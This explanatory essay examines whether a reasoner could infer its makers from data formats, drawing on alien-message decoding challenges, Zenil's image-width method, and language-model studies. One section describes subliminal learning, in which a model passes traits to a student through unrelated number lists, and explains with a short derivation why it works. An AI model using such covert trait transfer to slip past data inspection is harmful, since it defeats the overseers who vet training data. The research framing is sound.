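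Another commenter warned puzzle-makers not to copy human "historical accidents". Most media formats, the commenter said, are barely good enough to fool human senses and date from a time when storage was expensive. Stereo reduces the sound waves in a room to two channels, although people can judge direction much more finely than two channels allow. Creatures that relied on sound and movement might never have invented anything like a book. When someone suggested disguising a picture with the colour system of American television, the commenter asked why aliens would have invented that exact system.

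A sceptic who tried to make a properly alien file found this advice hard to follow. The sceptic converted a photograph of a bismuth crystal into the output of an imaginary sensor, with 24-bit readings, added noise and extra bits for detecting errors. Readers still found the picture, despite dividing the data into units of the wrong length and skipping most of it. One of them noticed a pattern of small blocks caused by JPEG compression, but at first took it for a feature of the sensor. The sceptic had looked for a picture in a lossless format but hadn't checked whether an earlier copy had been a JPEG.

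A human standard had therefore survived a deliberate attempt to disguise the data, but only a reader who knew about JPEG could recognise it. Someone who didn't might have kept believing that the aliens' sensor had an odd layout.

The bismuth file also tested the optimists' claim that the best way to compress a picture is to model the scene it shows. After some rearrangement of the data, the best general-purpose compressor reduced the file to 713,248 bytes. The best method written for the file reached 712,439 bytes, about 0.1 per cent less. It contained no model of the crystal. The contest required an exact copy, so even a program that described the crystal perfectly would have needed to store the noise. A test on many noiseless pictures of the same crystal would have been fairer to the optimists.

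### Finding the width of a picture

Optimists expect a reader to find an image's width by trial and error. A program can do this by choosing the width that gives the grid the shortest description. For example, the ones in the message 100100100100 form a solid column in rows of three, which is shorter to describe than the broken diagonal they form in rows of four.

Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, measured simplicity by dividing each grid into small blocks and looking up every block in a table. They had compiled the table by running many tiny programs and recording the output. A block counts as simple if the programs produced it often.

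Their main example was the message that the Arecibo radio telescope sent into space in 1974. It has 1,679 bits, which its designers meant readers to arrange in 73 rows of 23. Since 23 and 73 are both prime, the only other possible arrangements are a single line or the same grid turned on its side. Zenil and colleagues didn't rely on this hint, and their measure dipped at the correct width. In a set of six other images, the correct dimension was always among the three best candidates and came first in four. In a set of 102 images, the correct dimension gave the lowest score for about 80 per cent of them.

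Zenil and Uthamacumaran (2026), in *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods*, returned to the Arecibo message. The raw score gave a width of 11, and it gave the true width of 23 only after they corrected for the way grids of different shapes divide into blocks. They examined this correction after a first look at the data, which makes it less convincing than a rule fixed beforehand. But when they shuffled the bits 199 times, no shuffled message gave such a strong result at any width.

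They also inverted some of the bits to imitate a noisy signal:

| Bits inverted | Width 23 came first | Width 23 in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% of trials | 100% |
| 5% | 42% | 85% |
| 10% | 18% | 44% |
| 15% | 9% | 19% |

Multiples of 23 also score well, just as a unit of 5 grams did for weights that came in tens.

In the rest of their 2026 study, Zenil and Uthamacumaran looked for structure in undeciphered records. The Phaistos Disc, a clay disc from Bronze Age Crete, has signs stamped along a spiral on each face, with lines dividing them into groups. They trained a simple program on the dividing lines of one face and had it predict those of the other. It found 16 of 29 in one direction and 20 of 30 in the other. Results for khipu, the knotted cords of the Andes, were much weaker. The program matched 8.75 per cent of hidden cords to the cords they hung from, compared with 7.87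 per cent by chance.

None of this revealed what the signs or knots meant. The Arecibo message includes a rough drawing of a person, but Zenil and colleagues note that its pictures depend almost completely on human visual conventions. Finding the right width lets a program recover the drawing, but it doesn't show that the drawing represents a person.

### Messages that people wrote to be understood

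Astronomers have tested messages on one another since the early 1960s. Heller (2017) recounts in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* that Frank Drake sent an early version of the Arecibo message to nine colleagues. Only Bernard Oliver replied. He sent back a string of bits that formed a picture of an olive in a Martini glass, so he had evidently understood that the message was an image. About a year later, an engineer solved the message after seeing it in a magazine for amateur code-breakers.

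In April 2016 Heller posted a much longer message on Twitter and Facebook. Its 1,902,341 bits (7 × 359 × 757) formed seven pages, each 359 points wide and 757 high. The first page marked out the frame. The second counted from 0 to 756 in binary, and the third listed the first 757 prime numbers. The others showed a wave, one of the senders, their transmitter and four planets or moons, each under two large numbers.

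Those numbers gave the senders' height and lifespan. The announcement said that the signal had a frequency of about 452 megahertz, which corresponds to a wavelength of 66.3 centimetres, and that it came from a star 50 light years away. Above the wave, the first number stood for the wavelength and the second for the signal's travel time. A solver could find the senders' height by comparing the first numbers on the two pages:

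66.3 × (6.048 × 10³⁴) / (1.6368 × 10³⁴) ≈ 245 centimetres.

The second numbers give the lifespan:

50 × (4.2038 × 10⁵²) / (1.1677 × 10⁵²) ≈ 180 years.

By the deadline Heller had received 66 correct answers, about half of them fully independent. The other solvers had used online discussions and spoilers. Few of the answers he received before a spoiler appeared on 7 May were correct. Heller had also offered three hints, and in one he revealed that the message was a black-and-white image. But some people needed little help. collinsmark, in *René Heller's SETI Decrypt Challenge*, solved the challenge in a few hours and advised others to display the bits in a web browser and change the width of the window.

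The senders' height and lifespan are contingent traits, and solvers learned them because the message contained both numbers and a way to work out the units. Solvers also had a list of questions asking for the senders' typical height and lifetime, and Heller concedes that without it people might not have connected the numbers with the right properties. Many solvers thought the second number above the wave was its period, not the signal's travel time. The Planetary Habitability Laboratory (2016) published the answers and defended the choice of travel time because it showed that the senders knew the readers were there.

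The test's aliens were partly human in origin, since their transmitter was an artist's picture of a telescope planned on Earth. One participant noticed that the page width, 359, is the largest prime below 360, the number of degrees in a circle. This was a coincidence, but a reader looking for traces of the makers could easily have mistaken it for Babylonian influence. Heller doubts that a truly blind test is possible on Earth, because modern communication has connected all the cultures that practise astronomy.

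Another message, from the project *A Sign in Space*, took much longer to decode. Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?* describes the project as the work of an artist, a programmer and a scientist. The message looked like a map of stars when laid out as a picture. DePaulis reports in *A Sign in Space Message Decoded* that a father and daughter solved it on 7 June 2024, more than a year after the project began.

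They treated the picture as the starting position of a cellular automaton that works on two-by-two blocks of cells. They gave each block containing exactly one point a quarter turn and left all other blocks alone, a rule suggested by the message's header. After 6,625 steps, the 625 points formed diagrams of five amino acids for a single frame. Groups of 1, 6, 7 and 8 points stood for hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, and lines stood for the bonds between them.

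A chemist anywhere could count the protons in an atom, but drawing a bond as a line is a human habit. The solver and a chemist friend recognised the diagrams at once. Readers with a different notation might have run the same automaton without noticing the frame that contained them. Even after the message was solved, DePaulis was still inviting people to suggest what it meant.

### Facts that language models infer

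Language models have passed tests in which the answer never appears in the training data. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein, Owain Evans and colleagues trained models on the results of individual coin tosses, and the models could then identify whether the coin was biased. They trained other models only on pairs of numbers, x and f(x), and these models could then write a definition of f and calculate its inverse. In another test, they trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and several named ones, and it identified the city.

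These models combined evidence from separate examples, as a reasoner would have to do with standards. But their training had already covered coins, functions and geography. A reader with a map can usually locate a place on the globe from its accurate distances to three well-placed cities. Without a map, the distances between cities give only their positions relative to one another. Rotating or mirroring the whole pattern would leave every distance the same.

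A domain-restricted reasoner would be in a similar position with MP3's table of band boundaries. Without information about possible listeners, it might work out how the bands relate to one another but not that they describe an ear.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Data can also change a model without containing any information that a reader could identify. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Evans and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a favourite animal, produces lists of numbers with no reference to that trait. A "student" model trained on the numbers can acquire the trait. The effect depends on the two models having a common origin.

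A short calculation suggests why. Let both models start with the same weights, and let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. For an input x, this changes the teacher's output by roughly J(x)d, where the matrix J(x) records how much each weight affects the output. If the student takes a small training step of size ε to match the teacher's output on x, its weights change by

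εJ(x)ᵀJ(x)d.

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by d:

dᵀ(εJ(x)ᵀJ(x)d) = ε|J(x)d|².

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever x is about. Training on numbers can pass on a preference for owls because both models store that preference in the same place. A student with different starting weights would have a different matrix, and the direction d would have no special meaning in that model.

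The student in these experiments doesn't infer the teacher's trait from clues in the numbers, and a stranger who studied them might learn nothing about owls. Subliminal learning is therefore poor evidence that standards reveal their makers, but it matters to anyone who wants to build a domain-restricted reasoner. Suppose developers have an ordinary language model generate physics problems, then train a copy of its original weights on them. The copy could acquire some of the first model's human-like traits even if no problem mentions a person. Training new random weights instead would prevent this kind of transfer, though the language model's choice of problems could still reveal something about people.

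### Models trained on old text

Another way to create an ignorant model is to train it only on text from before a certain date, which Evans discusses in a post on "vintage" language models. Ignorance of later events is easier to check than ignorance of humans as a whole, because testers know what happened after the date and can ask about it.

Later knowledge can leak into a model's training data through a modern preface to an old novel, a librarian's note or a document with the wrong date. Suppose testers give a model 200 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about events after its cutoff. Random guessing would get about 100 right, and would get 120 or more only about three times in a thousand, so a score of 120 would suggest a leak.

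It wouldn't prove one, because an intelligent reader of old newspapers can predict some later events. The testers would have to compare the model with people who made forecasts at the time.

A model trained only on text from before 1900 would have learned a great deal about hands, eyes and ears, but nothing about JPEG or MP3. It could therefore be used to test whether a reader who understands people can recognise their senses in an unfamiliar table. A domain-restricted reasoner, by contrast, might contain information about how the format works but none about people.

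### An experiment on the missing case

None of these tests gave data in human formats to a capable reasoner with no human background. The human solvers had bodies like the puzzle-maker's, and the language models had read what people write. Zenil's program had neither advantage, but it only compares arrangements of data and can't form a theory about who made the data.

A better experiment would start with a system with random weights. Developers would train it on mathematics, simulated physics and computer programs, varying the number bases, units and file layouts at random. They would also have to teach it what a maker is without using people as the example. They could simulate thousands of invented creatures with different hearing, eyesight and numbers of colour receptors, then have another program design compression formats to suit each one. The system would learn to infer each creature's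 senses from its formats.

The system couldn't answer questions in English, and an English question about ears would give too much away. The testers could instead ask for numbers, such as the probability that the maker hears a tone of a given pitch and strength. They would express pitch as a fraction of the sampling rate, because an audio file doesn't define a second, and strength relative to the faintest sound the maker can hear. They would give the system a set of MP3 files and a decoder with the comments removed, and compare its answers with real hearing tests.

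To separate what the system learned from what it already expected, they would repeat the questions under several conditions:

| What the system receives | What its answers would show |
|---|---|
| No format at all | What it expects of any maker, or a leak if it already describes humans closely |
| Tables from human formats | What bare values reveal |
| Human files and a decoder | What the stored data adds |
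| Human tables with the entries shuffled | Whether it uses the pattern or only the range of values |
| Formats for invented creatures it hasn't seen | Whether it can read any maker's formats |

The testers could measure the gain in bits. If the system gave the correct answer a probability of 1/6 without the format and 1/3 with it, the format would have supplied one bit.

The last condition in the table matters most if the system fails on the human formats. If it also fails on the invented creatures' formats, it probably lacks the ability. If it reads those well and fails only on the human ones, that is probably because human formats contain too much history, such as the television equipment behind the compact disc's sampling rate. The simulated designers could imitate some of that history by reusing old equipment and copying one another.

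The experiment would test conclusions about senses better than conclusions about fingers. Testers can calculate how an efficient format should depend on a creature's hearing, but for the simulation they would have to guess how often creatures with eight fingers would count in tens. The system's conclusion about human hands would then largely reflect that guess.

A cheaper test could use existing language models. Researchers would design an audio format for an invented listener, remove all the labels and ask a model to describe the listener. The model's knowledge of humans could now mislead it. If the listener could hear up to 40,000 hertz and the model answered 20,000, it would probably have recalled the human limit instead of working out the answer from the data.
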